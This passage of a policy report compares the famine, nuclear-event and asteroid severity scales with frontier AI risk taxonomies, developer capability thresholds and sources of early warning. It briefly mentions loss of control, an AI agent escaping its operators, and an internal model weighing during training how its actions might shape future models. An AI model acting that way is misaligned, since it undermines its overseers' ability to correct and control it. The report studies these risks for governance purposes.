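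The IPC leaves an area unclassified if the evidence falls below that standard. In November 2025 it found famine with reasonable evidence in the Sudanese towns of El Fasher and Kadugli. Conditions in Dilling, another besieged town, seemed similar to those in Kadugli, but IPC's *Sudan* (2025) gives no phase for Dilling because analysts lacked data. This is honest, but it means an army can prevent a famine classification by keeping surveyors out of a town.

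An area's phase can also fall because people have left rather than recovered. The IPC (2026) found that food security in El Fasher and Kadugli had improved by May 2026, largely because the starving population had moved elsewhere. It still found 14 areas of Sudan at risk of famine.

### Governments that dispute the finding

Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC in December 2024, just before the committee reported that famine had spread to more areas. The government accused the IPC of issuing unreliable reports that undermined Sudan's sovereignty. The committee published its findings anyway, since it does not need the government's approval.

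Since then the IPC has also used a quicker format. In February 2026 it issued an alert that malnutrition had passed the famine threshold in two more areas of Sudan, Um Baru and Kernoi, but stated that this was not a famine classification (IPC, 2026). The alert format allowed it to publish one alarming measurement without waiting for the other two.

The dispute over Gaza was partly about method. In March 2024 the committee projected that famine was imminent in the north. In June, after more food had entered, it found that the evidence did not show a famine. In August 2025 it concluded with reasonable evidence that famine was under way in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the report "an outright lie".

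Israeli officials accused the IPC of lowering its threshold for malnutrition from 30 to 15 per cent. The IPC's rules already set a 15 per cent threshold for when health workers measure the circumference of children's upper arms instead of comparing their weight with their height, so the IPC did not change its rules for Gaza. Critics can still fairly question how well one measurement can stand in for the other, and the committee had to infer the death rate from incomplete records. More food reached Gaza after a ceasefire in October 2025, and in December the IPC found no area there in famine.

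A monitoring body's funders can also disrupt its work. In December 2024 FEWS NET withdrew a warning about northern Gaza after the US ambassador to Israel criticised its population figures. FEWS NET went offline in January 2025 when the US government froze foreign aid, and did not return until later that year.

### Somalia, 2011: eleven months of warnings

In August 2010, famine analysts began warning that a La Niña weather pattern would probably bring poor rains to the Horn of Africa. The autumn rains failed. In March 2011, FEWS NET warned that famine was possible in southern Somalia if the spring rains failed too. The UN declared famine in two regions on 20 July, after the spring rains had also failed.

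By then it was too late to respond well. The World Peace Foundation (2025) estimates that 490,000 people were in phase 5 during the famine and another 1.8 million in phase 4. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson estimated in 2013 that about 258,000 people died, roughly half of them children under five. Deaths had peaked at around 30,000 a month between May and August.

The analysts had judged the danger well, and donors had received the warnings. But the armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and obstructed or expelled aid agencies. The agencies also feared prosecution under US counter-terrorism laws if al-Shabaab obtained their supplies. Donors tended to wait for certainty, and much of the money came only after the UN had declared a famine. In effect, they used the top level of the scale as the alarm, although it measures a disaster already under way.

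Donors responded sooner in later droughts. In 2022 the committee found a risk of famine in south-western Somalia, but aid increased and the area never reached the thresholds. A study for the government, UNICEF and WHO still estimated that the drought caused about 43,000 extra deaths that year, so avoiding phase 5 is a poor measure of success. The risk returned in 2026 among displaced people around the city of Baidoa, but IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) reported in November that it was receding.

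### From Chernobyl to a duty to notify

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, instruments at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactive material on a worker's shoes, and the Soviet government admitted to an accident only that evening.

Governments responded by adopting the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the explosion, and it came into force a month later. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Under Article 2, in the treaty text published by the United Nations (1986), a state must "forthwith notify" directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) any other states that an accident may affect.

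The convention's duty to notify covers releases that have crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. It sets no deadline in hours, and the state where the accident happened is the first to judge whether the duty applies. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which researchers traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that one of its nuclear plants was responsible. The concentrations in Europe were harmless, so it is unclear whether the convention required Russia to notify anyone, but foreign instruments again provided the evidence.

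### The seven levels of nuclear events

Experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990, according to the IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009). The scale's main purpose is to help specialists, the media and the public understand each other, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *INES Rating Information and User's Manual*.

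| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Explosion of a waste tank at Mayak, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Fire at Vandellós, Spain, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | Failure of backup power at Forsmark, 2006 |
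| 1 | Anomaly | A minor breach of operating limits |

Raters assess how much an event harmed people and the environment, how badly it damaged the barriers that contain radiation, and how far it weakened "defence in depth", the layers of protection meant to prevent an accident even if one layer fails. The worst of the three ratings determines the level. Each level is about ten times as severe as the one below, according to the IAEA.

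The third question allows regulators to rate near misses. The 2006 failure at Forsmark released no radiation, but it disabled enough of the plant's emergency power to be rated level 2. A near miss can be rated no higher than level 3, however close it came to a catastrophe. This reserves the upper levels for real damage, but it may understate the danger.

The country where the event happened assigns the level. Almost 80 IAEA members have appointed national officers for the scale, and the agency encourages members to share information on events at level 2 or above.

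### Why Fukushima moved from level 5 to level 7

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The Japanese regulator provisionally rated the accident at level 4 the next day and at level 5 on 18 March. On 12 April it raised the rating to 7.

Most of the radiation had escaped in March. By April the regulator had a better estimate of the release, about 370,000 terabecquerels as the scale measures it, and another government body estimated 630,000. Level 7 begins at several tens of thousands. The accident had therefore been far more severe than level 5 for weeks before the official rating was raised.

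Some delay was unavoidable because scientists needed time to estimate releases from the wrecked reactors. But on 15 March France's regulator had already judged the accident to be level 6. Japan's regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which gave outsiders a reason to distrust its lower rating, although a regulator without that conflict of interest could also have underestimated the disaster in its first week.

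The low rating probably did less harm than one might expect, because officials based the evacuation order on conditions at the reactors. By the evening of 12 March, when the accident was provisionally rated level 4, the government had ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. Waiting for a level 7 rating would have delayed the evacuation by a month.

The final rating also misled some people by making Fukushima seem as severe as Chernobyl. Fukushima released only about a tenth as much radioactive material, but both accidents were rated at the top level because that level has no upper limit.

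### How the Torino scale combines probability and energy

Astronomers usually find a threatening asteroid years before it could hit, so they have to rate the danger while the impact is still uncertain. Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out their public scale in *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000). The scale divides a chart of impact probability against impact energy into regions, each numbered from 0 to 10. The table follows NASA's current wording.

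| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Practically no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do much damage |
| 1 | A routine discovery, with a collision extremely unlikely |
| 2 | A somewhat close pass that deserves astronomers' attention |
| 3 and 4 | At least a 1 per cent chance of local (3) or regional (4) destruction |
| 5 to 7 | A serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation (5) or global catastrophe (6 and 7) |
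| 8 to 10 | A certain collision, with local (8), regional (9) or global (10) effects |

An asteroid's impact energy depends on its mass and the square of its speed. A rocky asteroid 60 metres across, with a typical density of 2.6 tonnes per cubic metre, would release about as much energy as 10 million tonnes of TNT if it hit at 17 kilometres a second. Because mass grows with the cube of the width, a 40-metre asteroid would release the equivalent of about 3 million tonnes and a 90-metre one about 34 million. Early in an alert, astronomers may not know which of these sizes the asteroid is.

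A single number cannot convey everything about a risk. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, point out that the Torino scale gives an asteroid impact the same level whether it is 90 days or 90 years away. The scale also gives a 0 to any impact with an energy below 1 million tonnes of TNT, however likely it is. The object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 was below that limit, but it injured about 1,500 people, mostly through broken glass.

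Chesley and colleagues proposed a second measure for specialists, now called the Palermo scale. It compares a particular asteroid with the ordinary risk from all the others:

relative risk = P ÷ (f × T)

Here P is the probability of the impact, T is the number of years until it would happen, and f is the yearly chance that any object of at least the same energy hits Earth. The scale uses the estimate f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8), where E is the impact energy in millions of tonnes of TNT. A result of 1 means the asteroid is as threatening as the background risk. The published Palermo value is the logarithm of this result, so 1 becomes 0.

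The public asteroid scale needed clearer wording more than better calculations. In 2004 Binzel and colleagues published new wording after critics complained that the scale was scaring people, according to MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*. They kept the calculations the same but changed the description of levels 2 to 4 from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers".

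### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The asteroid 2024 YR4 was the most serious test of this system in 20 years.

| Date | Estimated chance of impact in December 2032 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | Very small | A telescope in Chile finds the asteroid |
| 29 December 2024 | Very small | It rises from Torino level 0 to level 1 |
| 27 January 2025 | Just over 1 per cent | It reaches level 3 |
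| 29 January 2025 | 1.3 per cent | Astronomers formally notify the UN |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1 per cent | The estimate peaks |
| 21 February 2025 | Under 1 per cent | The estimate falls below the threshold for notification |
| 24 February 2025 | 0.004 per cent | Astronomers issue the all-clear |

The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) provides for a warning when an object wider than 10 metres has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting Earth. The group, in which space agencies discuss how to deflect asteroids, chose 1 per cent as a compromise between alarming people unnecessarily and warning them too late to act. The paper also recommends starting preparations on the ground when the chance is above 10 per cent, the object is wider than 20 metres and the impact is less than 20 years away.

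*Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) was the first notification of a possible asteroid impact from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories and space agencies. A short table gives the probability, the date, the asteroid's likely size and the regions at risk, which ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. The notification also says when new information would come and that the chance of impact might rise to a few tens of per cent but would more likely fall. The UN's space office forwarded it to member states.

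A simplified example shows why the chance rose before it fell. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. Earth, nearly 13,000 kilometres wide, is on that line, so the chance of a hit is 1.3 per cent. Better observations then shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 per cent, though the asteroid's path has not changed. Once the line has shortened so much that it no longer includes Earth, the chance drops almost to zero.

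Some of the world's largest telescopes made the decisive observations in the second half of February, after moonlight had prevented any for a week (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). Meanwhile, three centres in the United States and Europe independently calculated the probability of impact and compared results. *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025) reports that the results agreed closely despite some differences in method.

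On 4 February, IAWN's steering committee agreed to notify again if the chance of impact passed 10 per cent, fell below 1 per cent, or was still above 1 per cent when the asteroid faded from view, according to the minutes in IAWN (2025). IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) followed three days after the estimate dropped below 1 per cent.

The thresholds still left room for judgement. Planning for a space mission was supposed to start at a 1 per cent chance of impact for objects wider than 50 metres, but estimates for 2024 YR4 ranged from 40 to 90 metres, and the space agencies decided it was too early. Later measurements put the width at about 60 metres, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026), so under a strict reading of the rule planning should have begun, though the delay did no harm in this case.

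2024 YR4 was a less exceptional danger than headlines suggested. Even at its peak, its estimated chance of hitting Earth was slightly lower than the background chance, meaning the chance that some other object at least as powerful would hit over the same period. The formula by Chesley and colleagues puts that background chance at about 3.7 per cent for an energy of 10 million tonnes of TNT and a period of just under eight years.

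### What separates the scales

| | Famine (IPC) | Nuclear events (INES) | Asteroids (Torino) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the level measures | Harm under way, with separate projections | Harm done, and safety layers lost | Probability and energy of a future impact |
| Who assigns it | A national team, with an independent committee for famine | The country where the event happened | Specialist centres, from shared observations |
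| Main weakness in the evidence | No access to the worst areas | Unclear releases in the first days | Few observations at first |
| How the level changes | New surveys or a committee review | Provisional ratings, then a final one | Recalculation with each new set of observations |

Astronomers can revise a level in public with little embarrassment because no government is to blame for an asteroid and anyone with a good telescope can check the result. Sudan and Israel had much more at stake in whether "famine" was declared, as Japan did in the rating of Fukushima. A severity scale for frontier AI would resemble the famine and nuclear scales in this respect, because a high level would reflect badly on a particular company and perhaps its government.

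The nuclear and asteroid systems also keep the duty to warn separate from the public scale. A state must report a dangerous release before anyone has rated it, and IAWN's notification threshold covers objects too small to register on the Torino scale. Famine analysts had no comparable trigger in 2011, when donors could read every warning and still decide when to pay. The UN's emergency fund has since begun to release some money when a forecast passes an agreed level. One of its first trials of this approach was in Somalia in 2020.

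## How could countries classify frontier AI risks in the same way?

Most lists of frontier AI risks include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, whether they were written in Brussels, Beijing or San Francisco. But governments have no common way to rate how serious a finding is. Developers have promised to act when their models reach certain levels of capability, and those levels differ between developers. Countries would probably get further by recording the same few facts about every risk than by looking for a perfect list or a single score.

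### Categories, severity and thresholds

People use the word "classification" for three different tools. A risk taxonomy sorts risks into kinds, by cause or by harm. A severity scale ranks events or dangers by seriousness, as the famine and nuclear scales do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines a capability threshold as a level at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. In a hospital, "burn" is a category, "third-degree" is a severity, and a rule that sends anyone with burns over a fifth of the body to a specialist unit sets a threshold.

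Confusing risk categories, developers' thresholds and scales for rating events leads to false agreement. Two governments can both file a finding under "cyberattacks" and still disagree about whether it is urgent. A model can also cross a developer's threshold before there is any event to rate.

### The main lists of risks

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) sorts eight risks by how the harm comes about. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, specifies four "systemic risks". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the World Internet Conference, groups risks into five areas, mostly by what the harm affects. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and the report's contributors include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud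 and the French safety group SaferAI.

For the MIT AI Risk Repository, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collect risks that other authors have described and sort them into seven domains. The repository had grown to 1,600 entries by September 2025, according to The Global Observatory.

| List | Categories |
|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malicious use (criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons); malfunctions (unreliability, loss of control); systemic risks (jobs, human autonomy) |
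| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
| World Internet Conference report | Misuse and crime; information integrity; critical systems; social cognition and structure; catastrophic and existential risks |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; AI safety and failures |

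The same word can mean different things on different lists. The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic" for risks that come from the widespread use of AI across society, such as job losses. EU law uses it for the danger of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A model that helped someone make a nerve agent would therefore pose a systemic risk under the EU's code but a malicious-use risk in the report. Mass unemployment is a systemic risk in the report but is not one of the four systemic risks in the code.

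Four of the risk areas in the World Internet Conference report describe a kind of harm, while "catastrophic and existential" mainly describes the size of the harm, so a cyberattack could move from one area to another merely by getting worse. Qiao and colleagues accept that one incident often belongs to several areas, and they classify it by its primary impact.

National frameworks classify different things. Qiao and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act ranks uses of AI by risk. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, from September 2026, separates risks inherent in the technology, risks in its application and the wider risks that derive from these. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises its framework around the steps in managing risk, such as mapping and measuring it.

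Countries could manage these differences if someone maintained a table showing where each category on one list belongs on the others. MIT's repository would be a sensible base because it already draws on many authors' lists. The table would be cheap and would let governments keep their own terms, but it would show only whether two governments were talking about the same kind of danger.

### Incidents, hazards and disasters

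The nearest thing to an international severity scale for AI comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI *hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses and can also include a model with a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet.

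The OECD also distinguishes serious incidents from ordinary ones, and calls an incident a disaster if it disrupts a community so badly that the community may be unable to cope. These levels are very coarse, since an incident counts as serious whether it kills one person or a hundred.

The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards does not rate them by severity, so a voice-cloning scam and a break-in by hundreds of AI agents could each count as one record. Qiao and colleagues report that the monitor held about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. Software gathers these records from the media, so part of the rise may reflect more coverage.

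Qiao and colleagues rate the severity of risks in words. They find "substantial actual harm" from misuse and from false information, limited current harm from social and structural risks, and potentially severe consequences from catastrophic ones. But an early-warning mechanism would have to rate individual findings rather than whole areas of risk, as they do.

### The thresholds that developers set

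METR listed twelve developers that had published policies with capability thresholds. Companies set these thresholds rather than governments, even under the EU's code. Measure 4.1 of the code, as paraphrased in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), has signatories set clear and measurable limits for each systemic risk they identify.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds:

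- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
- AI that could take the place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon of this kind, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
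- AI that people rely on heavily in high-stakes settings and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, making a later global catastrophe more likely.
- AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress.

None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks. This gap is surprising, since the cyber abilities of advanced models were the background to Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit access to Mythos. The company can still restrict a model without a threshold, but outsiders then have no stated level to check its decision against.

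OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It focuses on "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open new routes and needs safeguards during development too.

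On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, given suitable tools and access, could find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was already rewriting the framework.

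Google DeepMind (2025) reserves its "critical capability levels" for the threats that call for the strictest measures. In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. Its level for cyberattacks depends on how much a model helps attackers cause additional severe harm.

The best-known Chinese scheme includes an early warning. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed a "yellow line" to show that a system was approaching a "red line" of unacceptable danger. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, used both lines in their July 2025 framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that a model approaching a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight, while one that crosses a red line can face limits on further development or release. WHO's members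 rejected a similar lower level of alert in 2024.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested real models against these lines, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives the results for seven areas of risk. No model had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none had crossed it for cyber offence. The models were from the middle of 2025, and AI's cyber abilities have improved greatly since then.

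Fixed levels have also tended not to last. Anthropic used to attach lists of required controls to numbered "AI Safety Levels", but it stopped doing this for future models because the lists were too rigid. It had noted in 2025 that dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into discrete levels. In February 2026 it wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research, and that this took more subjective judgement than it would like. An international scale with five fixed levels would have the same problems.

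### One finding under nine schemes

Suppose a government institute tests a new model before its release. Twenty volunteers who have never hacked anything try to take over the controls of a simulated water plant. None succeeds without the model, but twelve succeed with its help. Nobody has attacked a real plant, so no harm has occurred.

| Scheme | Where the finding belongs | What follows |
|---|---|---|
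| International AI Safety Report | Cyberattacks, under malicious use | Nothing specific |
| EU code of practice | Cyber offence | The developer compares the risk with its own limit |
| World Internet Conference report | Misuse and crime, and critical systems | A response that depends on urgency and possible consequences |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Malicious actors, and dangerous capabilities under AI safety | Nothing |
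| OECD | A hazard, and perhaps a serious one | A record in the monitor, if the media report it |
| Anthropic | No matching threshold | The company decides for itself |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, perhaps at the High level | Safeguards before release |
| Google DeepMind | The cyberattack level, if the extra harm would be severe enough | Stricter security and limits on use |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Cyber offence, probably past the yellow line | Stronger protection and a controlled release |

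All four lists have a category for the finding, and officials in Brussels and Beijing would both recognise it as a cyber risk. They would also agree that it is not an incident as the OECD defines one, because Qiao and colleagues use much the same definition.

The thresholds agree much less, partly because they are based on different things. The experiment measures how much a model helps a beginner. This suits Google DeepMind's level, which depends on the help that attackers receive, but OpenAI's Critical level depends on what the model can do without human guidance. A model that explains every step to a novice might fall short of the Critical level, while one that attacks well-defended systems alone could reach it even if beginners found it useless. One experiment therefore cannot test for both levels, and countries would have to agree on what a test should measure before they compare thresholds.

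The biggest gap is that no international scheme gives governments an agreed measure of how serious a capability is before anyone has used it. Existing lists of risks identify the kind of danger but not its severity. Companies set thresholds in their own policies, but these describe what each company has promised to do about its own models, so they are little help in assessing a rival's model.

Experts from several countries want to fill this gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) calls for practical thresholds for unacceptable biological and chemical risk, and for clear red lines for loss of control. It treats defining them as a research problem and does not propose values. Its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Shanghai AI Laboratory. OpenAI also offers a starting point for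 shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026).

### What a shared record would contain

A shared scale would have to describe both possible and actual harms, and work for a voice-cloning scam, a pathogen and an AI agent that escapes its operators. Five facts would cover most of what a government needs to know. The table lists them for the water plant.

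| Fact | What officials would record | Entry for the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Possible severity | The worst plausible harm, in deaths, injuries, money or lost services | A town without safe water, with some deaths |
| Strength of evidence | The type of evidence, its quality and whether others have repeated it | One good experiment, on a simulated plant |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone could undo the harm or withdraw the danger | Engineers could restore the plant, and the developer can still hold back the model |
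| Spread | How many people and countries the harm could reach, and how fast | Every country that uses similar control systems |
| Time available | The time before someone could cause the harm | Until the model's release, or until a rival catches up |

Officials would need to record the test's conditions as well as its result. Qiao and colleagues report that frontier models have carried out multi-step attacks on practice networks without active defenders, but could not yet complete a whole attack on their own against a well-defended target. If nobody was monitoring the simulated plant, officials should note this in the entry for evidence, because a real plant might have staff who would notice the intrusion.

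Reversibility depends heavily on how the developer releases a model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or add a filter. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can download them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Because of this difference, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), produced on behalf of Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, gives separate guidance for such models.

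The release of weights also affects how long defenders have to prepare. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, puts models with public weights roughly 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones. If that gap held for this ability, a free model without working safeguards could coach the same novices within a year, whatever the first developer did. Water companies would have that long to strengthen their controls. No developer's threshold reflects this time limit, because each threshold applies only to that developer's own models.

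Some entries would still be guesses. Two experts could reasonably disagree about whether a failed water plant would kill three people or three hundred. But a record would show that they disagreed about the number of deaths, while a single rating might not distinguish this from a disagreement about how much to trust the experiment.

### Why one number would not do

Any rule for combining the facts into a single level involves judgements that readers cannot see in the final number, although ministers and journalists would understandably prefer a single level.

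Suppose officials rate severity and evidence from 1 to 5. Finding A, an early sign that a model could help design a new pathogen, is rated 5 for severity and 1 for evidence. Finding B, a fairly well-supported result about attacks on hospital billing systems, is rated 3 for both.

| Rule | Finding A | Finding B | More serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the ratings | 5 + 1 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | Neither |
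| Multiply the ratings | 5 × 1 = 5 | 3 × 3 = 9 | B |
| Number the levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, then add | 16 + 1 = 17 | 4 + 4 = 8 | A |

The evidence is the same in all three rows, but the order changes with the rule. The ratings show that 5 is worse than 4 but not by how much, so there is no correct way to add or multiply them.

Better measurements would solve only part of the problem, because a single score that combines likelihood and harm can hide differences that affect the response. A 1 per cent chance of harming a million people and the certainty of harming 10,000 both have an expected toll of 10,000 victims. But the first calls for prevention, and the second for help to people whom officials may already be able to find. A combined score can also leave out timing, as the Torino scale for asteroids does.

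A better headline would give the kind of response a danger needs. Qiao and colleagues come close with a grid of urgency against potential consequences.

| | More limited consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| High urgency | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Assess and add safeguards before release |
| Lower urgency | Manage routinely and review | Monitor for a long time and adjust |

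The grid is easy to use, but it sets no numerical limits for either axis. Urgency depends on whether harm is already under way, how fast it spreads and how much time is left to intervene. The water plant has suffered no harm yet. A government that thought an attack was close would demand safeguards before release, while one that expected to have years would choose monitoring. The grid also leaves out the strength of the evidence. Publishing the five entries beside the headline would let others see why two governments had chosen different squares.

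### Fournier-Tombs's advice to the Panel

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who led research for the UN's advisory body, wrote in The Global Observatory that the Panel needs a systematic method it can repeat every year. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether risks had fallen or whether a government's policies had worked. She described four ways in which the UN already assesses risk:

- The UN gathers the data and assesses the whole world, as in climate assessments.
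- The UN assesses individual countries, as in famine monitoring, although national teams do much of the work there.
- Countries assess themselves and report to the UN, which compiles the results, as in health.
- The UN publishes data, and countries carry out their own analysis.

She advised the Panel to begin with a global assessment if it wanted to publish in 2026, and to add national ones over time. Observatories at the OECD and UNESCO could collect the same measurements in as many countries as possible, and national institutes could assess their own countries under common guidance. But global assessments can miss local conditions, UN assessments of individual countries are expensive, and national reports vary in quality and often arrive late.

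The Panel's July report was a global assessment. A shared record would let the Panel add national assessments without starting again. One international body could fill in the severity of an attack on a water plant and the evidence for it, because these are much the same everywhere. Each country could then record its own exposure, which might be low if its plants run on manual valves and high if they are controlled remotely.

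Her point about repeating the method is the most valuable and perhaps the hardest to put into practice. The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope in 2026, so readers cannot use it to track bias or privacy from one edition to the next. Shanghai AI Laboratory's first analysis covered seven areas, while the February 2026 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on five. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023. Each change may have been an improvement, but together they make trends hard to see. When the Panel changes a definition, it could publish figures under both the old and the new method for a year, as statisticians do.

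### Do catastrophic risks crowd out present ones?

One objection to all these schemes is that words like "catastrophic" draw attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson made a similar objection as part of their criticism of the Panel's September brief. The objection has some support. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its framework, and none of Anthropic's thresholds concerns fraud or sexual deepfakes, yet the OECD's records include a great deal of deepfake fraud, impersonation and false content.

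Defenders reply that a narrow list does not mean other risks are neglected. Bengio and colleagues say they chose risks at the frontier because scientific understanding is weakest there, and they left the rest to others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that many developers have separate policies for a broad range of other risks. Present and future harms also call for different work. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues consider the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images comparatively mature, and say the main problems are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people can remove. Another scientific warning would add little there, whereas a warning about an engineered pandemic is useful only if it comes before anyone is harmed.

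This reply is convincing about the division of labour but less convincing about attention. Qiao and colleagues themselves start from the fact that public attention and resources for governance are limited, and a busy minister may well read only the page headed "existential".

Recording the facts separately would reduce this problem. An entry for sexual deepfakes would show strong evidence, victims in many countries and harm that has already begun. An entry for a speculative catastrophe might show extreme severity, weak evidence and unknown timing. Both could justify action, and a government could fund police and victim support for the first and research for the second. A single score that gave most weight to severity would always rank the catastrophe higher.

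## What information would the mechanism need, and who holds it?

An early-warning mechanism for frontier AI would need to know what new models can do, how they behave, and what has already gone wrong. Developers hold most of this information. Laws in Europe, the United States and China make them report some of it, but mostly after an incident, and none names the UN as a recipient.

### Six sources of early signs

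| Source | What it can reveal | How early | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on computing power | That someone is training an unusually large model | Months before release | Developers, cloud companies and chip suppliers |
| Tests during development | New abilities and unexpected behaviour | Weeks or months before release | The developer |
| Capability evaluations before release | Whether a nearly finished model can do specific dangerous things | Days or weeks before release | The developer, outside testers and some AI safety institutes |
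| Monitoring of use | Misuse and failures | From first use, including use inside the company | Whoever runs the model |
| Incident and near-miss reports | Weaknesses that have already caused trouble | After one event, but perhaps before a worse one | Developers, victims and authorities |
| Whistleblowers | What a company knows and has not disclosed | At any stage | Employees and contractors |

Computing power gives the earliest sign because training a frontier model takes more of it than a developer can easily hide from its suppliers. A training run of 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) would take about 58 days on 50,000 chips if each chip managed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A cloud company that rented out those chips would know of the run about two months before the model was finished. However, it would not know what the model could do, and developers keep finding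 ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. The US government required reports on large training runs under a 2023 executive order. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

Tests during development can reveal how a model behaves before anyone outside the company knows it exists. OpenAI has described an internal model that, during training, sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. The company has a web page for such "misalignment reports and notices", but it decides what to post. The signs that OpenAI staff noticed in May 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, also came from internal testing.

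Governments see more of the evaluations that developers arrange shortly before release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. Its first public overview covered more than 30 of them and gave the results in aggregate, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). But developers can evidently decline testing. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the Institute, the first time it had done so.

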